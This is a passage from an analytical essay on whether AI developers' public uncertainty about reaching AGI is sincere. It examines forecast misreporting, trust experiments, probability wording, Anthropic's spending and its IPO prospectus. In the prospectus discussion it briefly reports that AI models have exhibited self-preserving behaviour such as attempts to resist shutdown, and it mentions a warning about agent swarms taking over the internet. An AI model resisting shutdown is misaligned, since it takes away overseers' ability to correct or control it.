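The error started with larger newspapers. The *Guardian*, the *Independent* and the *Daily Mirror* were among those that covered the January forecast as a retreat, and the AI Futures Project listed their mistakes. Some reporters implied that the group had been confident of AGI in 2027. Several compared the year the group had previously considered most likely with the new output of a computer model, which is a different kind of number. They also attributed the dates on the group's website to Kokotajlo,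 though these used his colleague Eli Lifland's assumptions, and that mistake is probably the source of the 2034 date.

The forecasters accepted some of the blame, admitting that they hadn't displayed their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently. They changed the website to show Kokotajlo's assumptions first, but by then the story had spread. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* opens by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", which sounds more like withdrawing a warning than moving a very uncertain median by a few years.

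Forecasters can drop their own qualifications too. A heading in the Forecasting Research Institute's report on its spring 2026 survey gives experts' median forecast for AGI as 2050. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The 2050 date was the median answer to a separate question about when this would happen if it happened at all. Together, those answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so an even chance would come several years later.

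### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Developers might avoid stating uncertainty because they fear looking incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether that fear is justified in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the estimate with a statement that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated how uncertain the number seemed, how much they trusted it, and how much they trusted the people who produced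 it.

The table shows the combined results of the four online experiments. Each effect is the difference from giving the estimate alone, measured in standard deviations, which describe how much people's ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Rating | Words only | Range with an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.88 | +0.43 |
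| Trust in the number | −0.55 | −0.15 |
| Trust in the people behind it | −0.21 | −0.03 |

A range therefore had almost no effect on trust in the source, while a vague sentence reduced it somewhat. People seem to have imagined more uncertainty than there was when they weren't given limits. The size of the uncertainty mattered surprisingly little. In the second experiment, people who read that the figure could be "a lot" higher or lower reacted much like those who read "slightly".

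When the researchers instead added the single word "estimated" to an unemployment figure, readers thought it no more or less certain than the bare number. Readers might also miss the "could" in Hassabis's "could be the entirety", though nobody tested that word.

The BBC experiment used a real news story in October 2019. Some readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, others that it had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and in the statisticians didn't measurably change. The fourth online experiment suggests that this could also hold for a contested subject. People who disliked immigration trusted migration figures less, but seeing the uncertainty affected them the same way it affected everyone else.

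All of these figures described the present or recent past. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues also tested predictions. For their main study, in spring 2020, they showed 10,519 people in 12 countries an estimate that 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 would need hospital care. The estimate came with a range of 10% to 34%, a sentence saying there was some uncertainty, or neither. In a second study, they asked 2,309 people in the UK about current or projected deaths.

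Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source, even when the number was a projection. Saying only that uncertainty existed could lower trust in both. This is the closest anyone has come to testing a bare "we don't know", and it suggests that developers who say only that could lose trust.

These experiments still differ importantly from a forecast of AGI. A range around a hospital admission rate describes how far a count might be off, while a developer who gives scaling a 40% chance of reaching AGI is describing a degree of belief. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* points out that van der Bles and colleagues didn't test numbers of that second kind. Their participants were also judging government statisticians and other official sources, which have less obvious reasons to exaggerate than a company raising money.

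The kind of uncertainty may also matter. In a 2020 review of earlier experiments, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that error ranges and probabilities generally left credibility unchanged or improved it, while disagreement among experts tended to lower it. A company whose researchers are split might therefore lose more trust by saying "we disagree" than by saying "we don't know", even though "we disagree" is more informative.

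There is even less evidence about AI itself. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a March 2024 survey of 2,440 US adults by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. They told three groups that experts expected AI to be capable of replacing workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. The dates barely affected when people expected to lose their jobs or which policies they supported. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job losses, perhaps because people found it more believable.

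The university's announcement of that study is itself muddled. It says near the top that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but further down that only the longest timeline had a significant effect. Menon and Zhang also varied only the date, not how confident the experts sounded. No published experiment appears to have tested how people read a developer's "we don't know" about AGI, so any advice on wording has to rely on studies of unemployment, disease and climate.

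McMahon (2025), in *Understanding Uncertainty*, registered an experiment that may be more relevant. It would test whether forecasters who state their uncertainty keep more credibility when events prove them wrong. For developers, that could matter more than the first impression, since many of the dates they have given for AGI will pass within a few years.

### What the public already expects

When a statement is vague, listeners rely on what they already believe about when AGI will arrive, and surveys have found different beliefs. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that Americans in 2023 expected AGI within five years. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) surveyed 1,026 people in Sweden about several possible developments, and many expected human-level AI only after twenty years or more. The two surveys differ in country, year and wording, so the gap doesn't show that people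 changed their minds. The Swedish survey's researchers also doubted how informed such guesses are.

Questions about a specific, measurable ability are easier to interpret. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey from April and May 2026, participants predicted when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take human experts at least eight hours. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. The public also guessed that by the end of 2026, the longest tasks AI could manage at that success rate would be ones that take experts three hours. METR recorded a model at three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

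If that horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the pace METR found in November for its usual 50% measure, it would have reached eight hours around October 2026. By that rough calculation, the public's date was about a decade too late. Todd's comparison of forecasts supports the same conclusion.

The public's expectations also moved little while AI was improving quickly. The institute asked superforecasters and the public how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Over nine months, the public's average answer rose from 7.18 to 7.25, while the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

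Public expectations of AI are low, and so is trust in the companies developing it. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, about six in ten Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The question covers conduct in general, so someone could distrust a company with personal data and still believe its forecasts. Brookings concludes in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* that people in the US and UK are more concerned than optimistic about AI. It also warns that too few surveys repeat the same questions over time, which makes any trend in trust hard to establish.

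### Reassurance, hint or evasion

Three people can take three incompatible messages from the same "we don't know." Someone who expects slow progress may hear that nothing much is coming. She reasons that there is no need to prepare if the company building the technology can't say that it will work. She has mistaken uncertainty for a prediction that little will change. This may be the most common mistake, given how far the public has underestimated AI, but nobody has measured how common it is.

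When a doctor says "we don't know whether the lump is cancer", patients rarely take it as an all-clear, because the doctor also books a biopsy. A developer who says "we don't know" usually announces no such next step, so listeners have to guess how seriously to take the statement.

Another listener may take "we don't know" as a hint that AGI is near, reasoning that the company could easily have said no. Suppose he starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that AGI is close, and that a company would say "we don't know" 60% of the time if it were close and 30% of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, his estimate should rise to 33%. But a company that is far from AGI also has good reason not to say no, since investors would leave. If he thinks both kinds of company would give that answer equally often, his estimate should stay at 20%.

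The same arithmetic shows why a bare "we don't know" settles so little between people who disagree. One listener might give scaling a 5% chance of reaching general intelligence and another 90%. If both think the company would be equally likely to say "we don't know" whether or not scaling will work, neither should change their estimate. Each can still quote the company in support, the sceptic stressing that even the developers don't know and the enthusiast that even they can't rule it out.

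A third listener may take the answer as evasion. Sometimes it is, and outsiders can't tell when. Van der Bles and colleagues cite earlier work by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic in which some participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while others took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. No wording will satisfy everyone, but a speaker who gives a number and the reasons for it gives a suspicious listener something to check.

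How people react to a hedge may also depend on what the speaker is unsure about. Kerr and colleagues discuss the idea that people forgive uncertainty about the future because nobody can know it. By that reasoning, people would forgive "We don't know when AGI will arrive," but "We don't know whether our method works" sounds more like a gap in the speaker's expertise, even when outside experts are just as unsure.

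### Wording that survives quotation

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, has tried to solve this problem by giving probability words fixed meanings. In its reports, "very likely" means a chance of at least 90%, "likely" means at least 66%, and "about as likely as not" means 33% to 66%. Authors separately rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree.

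Readers don't follow the IPCC's definitions of terms like "very likely" very well. In studies from 2009 onwards, including one across 24 countries, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people what probabilities they took from the IPCC's sentences. People gave numbers much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they underestimated what was "very likely" and overestimated what was "very unlikely". Printing the numerical range beside the term brought their answers closer to the official meaning. Defining the term elsewhere in the report isn't enough, since few readers consult the definition.

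Kejriwal (2026) reports in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* that people take "likely" to mean about 65%, just below the IPCC's minimum for the word. Chatbots use it to mean about 80%. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a developer's interview could therefore get a different probability from the one the developer meant, with no sign of the change.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and many governments support, is the nearest equivalent to the IPCC's reports for AI. Its first full edition, in January 2025, mainly described possible futures. It said that progress could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, and that experts disagreed about which to expect. This wording makes the report hard to quote as reassurance, because it mentions the fast case alongside the slow one. But it gave no probabilities, so readers who thought extremely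 rapid progress was very unlikely had no reason to change their minds. Gustafson and Rice's evidence also suggests that wording based on expert disagreement is the kind most likely to reduce credibility.

Bengio's team had reason to be cautious, because AGI has no equivalent of the decades of records that climate scientists use to check their models. Still, they could have surveyed their own contributors and published the spread of answers beside the three cases, with a definition and a date. That would have shown how likely the experts thought each case was and how much they disagreed.

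A developer could do the same in one sentence. With invented numbers, it might say, "We think there's about a 40% chance that methods public in December 2026 will meet this definition of AGI by 2030, and our senior researchers' estimates run from 15% to 70%." Readers couldn't take a 40% chance as reassurance or as a hint that AGI is nearly here. People with better evidence could also challenge the estimate, which makes it harder to accuse the developer of evasion. The statement gives a central estimate with a range because van der Bles and colleagues found that this format did the least damage to trust.

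Giving numbers won't prevent every misreading. The AI Futures Project published full probability distributions, and reporters still confused its most likely year with its median. A headline writer could turn the example into "AI firm sees 70% chance of AGI by 2030". Extra figures make such headlines easier to write, so a speaker should lead with one number and use the same kind of number every time. When a forecast changes, the speaker should give the old and new medians side by side.

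In spoken remarks, the order of the clauses may matter more than the numbers. Hassabis could have said in December that AGI would probably need one or two breakthroughs as big as the transformer, though scaling might be enough. A reporter who quoted only half of that sentence would most likely have kept the first half, which was what Hassabis believed.

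## Do the companies' spending, plans and filings fit their stated uncertainty?

Some critics suspect AI developers are lying when they say they don't know whether scaling will lead to general intelligence. They argue that a company wouldn't spend so much on its methods if it really didn't know whether they would work. Anthropic has signed leases and other deals that oblige it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the coming years, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026).

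In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) applies the idea that conduct is better evidence of belief than words are. Judging by what Anthropic does, CA23 thinks its real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it can control, pause to use its lead for safety research, and then go on to superintelligence. A company with that strategy must think superintelligence is possible, but it could still doubt that scaling is enough to get there.

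### What a large bet reveals

Suppose a project costs 1 unit of money, returns 20 if it leads to AGI and returns nothing if it doesn't. The average return equals the cost when the chance of success is 5%. A company that put the chance at 10% would expect an average return of twice the cost, even though it thought the project would probably fail.

Real projects usually recover something when they miss their main goal. If R is the return on success and S is the amount recovered on failure, the break-even probability is:

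p* = (1 − S) / (R − S)

| Return if the project reaches AGI | Nothing recovered on failure | Half recovered | 80% recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 20% | 11% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 17% |

So heavy spending implies great confidence only when success would pay little more than the project cost and failure would leave almost nothing. A delayed return raises the chance of success needed to justify the spending. If the return of 20 came after ten years and investors wanted 15% a year, it would be worth only about 5 today, and the break-even chance with nothing recovered would rise from 5% to 20%. A company could put its chance of success above 20% and still have a lot of doubt.

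An outsider also can't tell from a company's spending how confident it is, because the spending depends on the size of the payoff it hopes for too. A 90% chance of doubling the money and a 9% chance of multiplying it by twenty are both worth 1.8 times the stake on average. Two companies could therefore spend the same amount, one because it was nearly sure of a modest payoff and the other because it saw a small chance of an enormous one.

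The critics have a better argument if they look at the share of its wealth that a company stakes. In 1956 the physicist John Kelly worked out how much a gambler should bet to make her wealth grow as fast as possible over many bets. For a bet that returns 20 or nothing, her stake as a share of her wealth should be:

share = p − (1 − p)/19

Under Kelly's rule, a gambler should bet nothing at a 5% chance of winning, about 5% of her wealth at a 10% chance, and about 47% at a 50% chance. Anthropic's $900 billion of commitments equals 60% of the $1.5 trillion at which investors valued the company in November. The gambler would bet that share of her wealth only if she thought she had about a 62% chance of winning.

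That figure depends heavily on assuming that failure leaves nothing. If ordinary sales recovered 80% of the money, the required chance would fall to about 13%. Kelly's gambler is also betting everything she owns, while most shareholders aren't. Someone with 2% of her savings in Anthropic can reasonably want it to take risks that would be reckless with the rest of her savings.

### Reasons to spend that don't depend on AGI

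Anthropic's customers already pay for what its chips produce. The company took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, with an operating margin of 8% even after the cost of paying staff in shares (Hobart, 2026, *Understanding Anthropic*). Revenue rose to $16.8 billion in the third quarter (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Hobart implies that the margin had shrunk or disappeared by then because Anthropic was spending more on growth.

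At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in about $67 billion a year, slightly less than the $70 billion it has committed to spend on computing and infrastructure over the next twelve months. It also has to cover salaries and other costs. But it had $131 billion in hand in October, by Mowshowitz's count, and its share sale in November raised roughly $80 billion more. Together, those sums would cover about three years of spending at $70 billion a year. Ortutay warns that Anthropic is likely to use up its cash quickly if its spending grows as planned, and that the company still makes a loss under standard accounting rules. Mowshowitz attributes the reported loss of about $80 billion to a rise in the company's own value, which increased the recorded cost of some of its notes.

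The other $830 billion is harder to explain by current sales. Assuming it is spread evenly over nine years, Anthropic would owe about $92 billion a year. The company couldn't pay that out of today's revenue, so it is clearly counting on growth, though not necessarily on AGI. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter alone, and could reach $92 billion a year through sales of better versions of its existing programming tools.

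Hobart says Anthropic made one big bet from the start, on scaling laws as the way to create "generally useful AI". Four of its seven founders had helped write the 2020 paper on scaling laws and left OpenAI ten months later. This is good evidence that they expected larger models to be more useful, but weaker evidence that they thought larger models would be enough for AGI, a much more demanding target.

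Competition can also make a company spend more than its hopes for AGI would justify. A company whose existing business is worth $10 billion might face a rival whose slightly better models would take half of it. The company should be willing to pay $4 billion for a data centre that prevents this, even if it sees no chance of reaching AGI, because it would save $5 billion. The rival would reason in the same way. Both could spend heavily for years because whichever stopped first would expect to lose business to the other.

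Spending on chips is even weaker evidence about whether scaling is sufficient than about AGI in general. Researchers can use the same chips to train a larger version of today's model or to test many possible replacements for the transformer. Even a company that was sure something was missing would need a lot of computation to find it. How a company divides its research budget would be better evidence, because a company certain that scaling was sufficient would have little reason to fund new architectures, but companies rarely publish that information.

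Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors aren't obliged to seek the highest return. They have to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, might think powerful AI is coming whatever they do and want a careful company to be among those building it. They might then accept a bet that an ordinary investor would refuse.

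In the first section, sincerity was hardest to defend for a company whose plan pays off only if scaling succeeds, and which has no other research or way to cover its debts. Anthropic doesn't fit that description. Its $6.2 billion debt, which Ortutay notes the company calls "substantial", is less than a twentieth of the cash it held in October. Its $900 billion of commitments expose it much more to a slowdown in its business than to being wrong about AGI.

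### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. The filing includes a prospectus, which describes the business to potential investors and lists the "risk factors" that could cost them money. The prospectus is a useful test of the company's sincerity because Anthropic wrote it for people who were about to invest tens of billions of dollars.

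Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counted 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But length alone doesn't show how worried the company is. The second-longest section in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, is from Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker that few people regard as a threat to humanity. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that such long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

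According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warned in the filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. It also warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophic accident. Nolan called these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures any company has made before going public.

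Mowshowitz read the same document and thought Anthropic was playing down the danger. In his view, the company mentions existential risk only briefly and treats controlling AI as a fairly ordinary problem, because it wants to keep its grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. Both readings can be right, because the warnings are extreme for a prospectus but mild for Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 25%. The warnings that Nolan and Ortutay quote include no such estimate.

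Anthropic's statements about the speed of progress show a similar contrast. It told investors that its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which could harm its business. A month earlier, Amodei, its chief executive, had warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. The two statements are compatible, but the one to investors did not indicate that he was thinking in months.

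On automated research, the prospectus is closer to what Anthropic says elsewhere. The company wrote that its models produce "a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform our research". In its August Risk Report, it had said that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to a news feed from the brokerage Webull. Anthropic was less sure of this estimate than before, because models had begun to reach the maximum scores on its most concrete tests. The word "increasingly" fits the estimate, but it is vague enough to fit a much lower or higher one.

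Mowshowitz thinks, based on the prospectus, that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI with less and less human help, and that the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. If he is right, Anthropic has told investors that its success depends on automated research, which goes well beyond a routine warning.

A company with such a plan probably has some view about whether AI can take over AI research. But it could adopt the plan while giving it a 40% chance of success if it thought rivals would otherwise win. The plan is also compatible with real doubt about scaling. In the formula P(AGI) = q + (1 − q) × r, automated research mostly raises r, the chance that someone finds a missing idea in time. A company certain that scaling would suffice would have less need to automate the search for new ideas, although it would still want the faster engineering.

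None of this put investors off. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that Anthropic sold its shares above the $70 to $78 range it had first proposed, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. That is about 22 times its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate, so buyers must expect a lot of growth. The price doesn't show whether they expect AGI, or whether they took the warnings seriously and decided that the possible gains were worth the risk.

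OpenAI doesn't plan to list its shares until 2027, so outsiders can't yet compare its executives' claims about having reached AGI with a prospectus.

### Why a prospectus contains so much caution

US law gives companies strong reasons to warn investors about as many risks as possible. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue a company over a seriously false or misleading statement or important omission in its IPO papers, without having to prove that it meant to deceive them. Leaving out a warning could cost the company billions of dollars, while including an unnecessary one only adds a paragraph to the filing.

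Such warnings commit a company to little. Before Anthropic filed, the news site Semafor drafted some mock risk factors for its article *How do you price the end of the world?* One warned that the company couldn't promise its products wouldn't bring down civilisation, a statement that would be true whether the chance was one in a billion or 90%.

Forecasts are particularly risky because a plaintiff can easily describe one that turns out wrong as a false statement. In 1995 Congress created a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements, which are a company's statements about future results, plans or expectations. As Securities Law Blog explains, the safe harbor protects a forecast if it comes with meaningful warnings, if it is too minor to matter to investors, or if the plaintiff can't prove the speaker knew it was false.

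The safe harbor doesn't cover IPOs. The law's text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, excludes any forward-looking statement "made in connection with an initial public offering". FindLaw's *Securities Litigation* says this exclusion applies even if the statement has all the proper warnings. Anthropic therefore couldn't rely on the safe harbor for a forecast in its IPO prospectus, however carefully worded.

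Courts offer a substitute, the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which a forecast isn't misleading if enough cautionary language surrounds it. The doctrine applies to IPO filings, among other cases, according to Securities Law Blog. Companies also must not intend the forecast to deceive investors, and the exact standard varies between federal appeals courts, according to *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a guide from the US law firm Venable. Venable says that warnings good enough for the safe harbor will almost certainly satisfy the doctrine too. Those warnings need to name specific and important risks, including relevant events that have already happened, and avoid generalities that are true of any company.

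Lawyers therefore have a reason to put very specific dangers into a prospectus whether or not the company's leaders worry about them. They also have a reason to leave forecasts out. Amanda Rose, a law professor, told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the exclusion suppresses nearly all public disclosure of management's projections in IPOs, and argued that this harms reasonable investors. If Anthropic's leaders had an internal date for AGI, it would be very unlikely to appear in the prospectus, so its absence there is no sign that they don't have one.

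The same liability makes some parts of a prospectus unusually good evidence. It is much easier to prove in court that a statement about the past or present was false than that a forecast was, so companies have to be careful with such statements. In a passage that Hobart quotes, Anthropic wrote that models, including its own, "have exhibited, and may in the future exhibit" unexpected self-preserving behaviour, such as attempts to resist shutdown. Investors could hold "have exhibited" against the company if it were untrue, but "may in the future exhibit" gives them almost no information. The $900 billion of commitments and the statement that models write a large share of the code also concern the past or present, and they reveal more than the warnings around them.

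Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, the safe harbor can cover its new forecasts, although not the ones it made for the IPO. If its executives soon start giving investors bold dates for powerful AI, with warnings attached, the law probably explains more of the prospectus's caution than doubt does. If they stay vague despite the better protection, doubt becomes a more plausible explanation.

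### Reasons to sound sure and reasons to sound unsure

Outside a prospectus, AI companies often have an incentive to sound confident. Investors will find it easier to back a company that says it knows how to reach AGI. Talented researchers with several job offers will find it easier to join one, since few people want to spend years on a method their employer thinks might fail. A developer that thought scaling probably wouldn't reach AGI would therefore have good reason not to say so.

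Saying "we don't know" can also benefit a company. The statement is very hard to sue over and gives journalists no deadline to check. It can also help the company resist regulation, because lawmakers are less likely to restrict a technology that may never exist. But a company that wanted strict rules, perhaps because it expected to cope with them better than smaller rivals, would gain more by insisting that AGI was close.

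These pressures make it risky to infer that a company is insincere just from whether it sounds confident or uncertain. A critic who already distrusts AI companies can explain a confident yes as salesmanship and a hedge as legal protection, but an answer isn't evidence of insincerity if the critic would have read any other answer the same way.

Comparing what the same people say to different audiences is more informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, valued the prospectus because it showed how Anthropic's message to investors differed from its other rhetoric. But the difference he found was mainly about danger. Both in public and in the prospectus, the company says it expects AI to keep improving and to take over more of its research. The comparison gives good reason to suspect that Anthropic tones down its fears for investors, but much less reason to suspect that it privately knows whether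 scaling is enough.

### The comparison with tobacco and oil companies

Some industries have used scientific doubt dishonestly. From the 1950s, American tobacco companies told the public that nobody had proved smoking caused cancer, and they kept saying so long after the evidence was strong and some of their own scientists had accepted it. In 1969 an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". The oil company Exxon is the best-known later example. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared its internal climate projections from 1977 to 2003 with what happened. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, yet in public the company had stressed how uncertain climate models were.

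Both industries claimed doubt about something that outside scientists had largely settled, so it's reasonable to be suspicious when a rich company says that nobody knows what its product will do. But outside scientists haven't settled whether scaling leads to AGI, and if anything, the AAAI's 2025 survey found them more pessimistic than the companies. A developer that said "we don't know" at the time was more optimistic about its own method than most of the researchers who answered.

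Another difference is that the tobacco and oil companies had internal findings that contradicted their public statements. Critics haven't produced anything comparable from an AI developer on whether scaling is enough. Exxon's scientists could project how much the planet would warm, but AI developers may not be able to produce such findings yet, because none of them can calculate how much computation general intelligence would take.

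AI developers also often stress the dangers of what they sell, which cigarette makers never did. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Some employees go further than their leaders. Semafor reported that an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%.

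This reply is weaker than it looks, because talk of danger can be good for business. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos, was too risky to release to the public. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, suggested that this unusual stance could pay off in the long run for a company preparing to sell shares. Calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power, whereas a cigarette company gets no similar benefit from admitting that its product causes cancer.

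Dramatic warnings can also draw attention away from other harms. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the company had said little about the risks to everyone else. That is mostly normal for a prospectus, which the law requires to describe risks to people who buy the shares. Chakravorti proposes a second document for the public, which would help because a company could be candid about its products without weighing every sentence for its effect on the share price.

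The comparison with tobacco fits best where a company could reduce the uncertainty but chooses not to. OpenAI won't discuss how it built GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence about its research that METR found most informative. Both have an ordinary reason for secrecy, since rivals would copy what they published. But a company that says nobody knows whether current methods are enough, while withholding some of the best evidence, is partly responsible for that uncertainty.

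The public learned what tobacco companies believed largely because lawsuits in the 1990s forced them to release millions of internal documents. A similar lawsuit might show whether AI developers were sincere, but careful warnings could make that less likely. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, before a decision called *Asher*, judges could usually decide from the text alone whether a company had warned investors well enough to qualify for the statutory safe harbor. The *Asher* court held that investors were entitled to see internal documents first, unless the company had named the specific risk that later came true. Under that rule, a company that warns specifically about every way its forecasts could fail has a better chance of ending a lawsuit before anyone reads its private forecasts.
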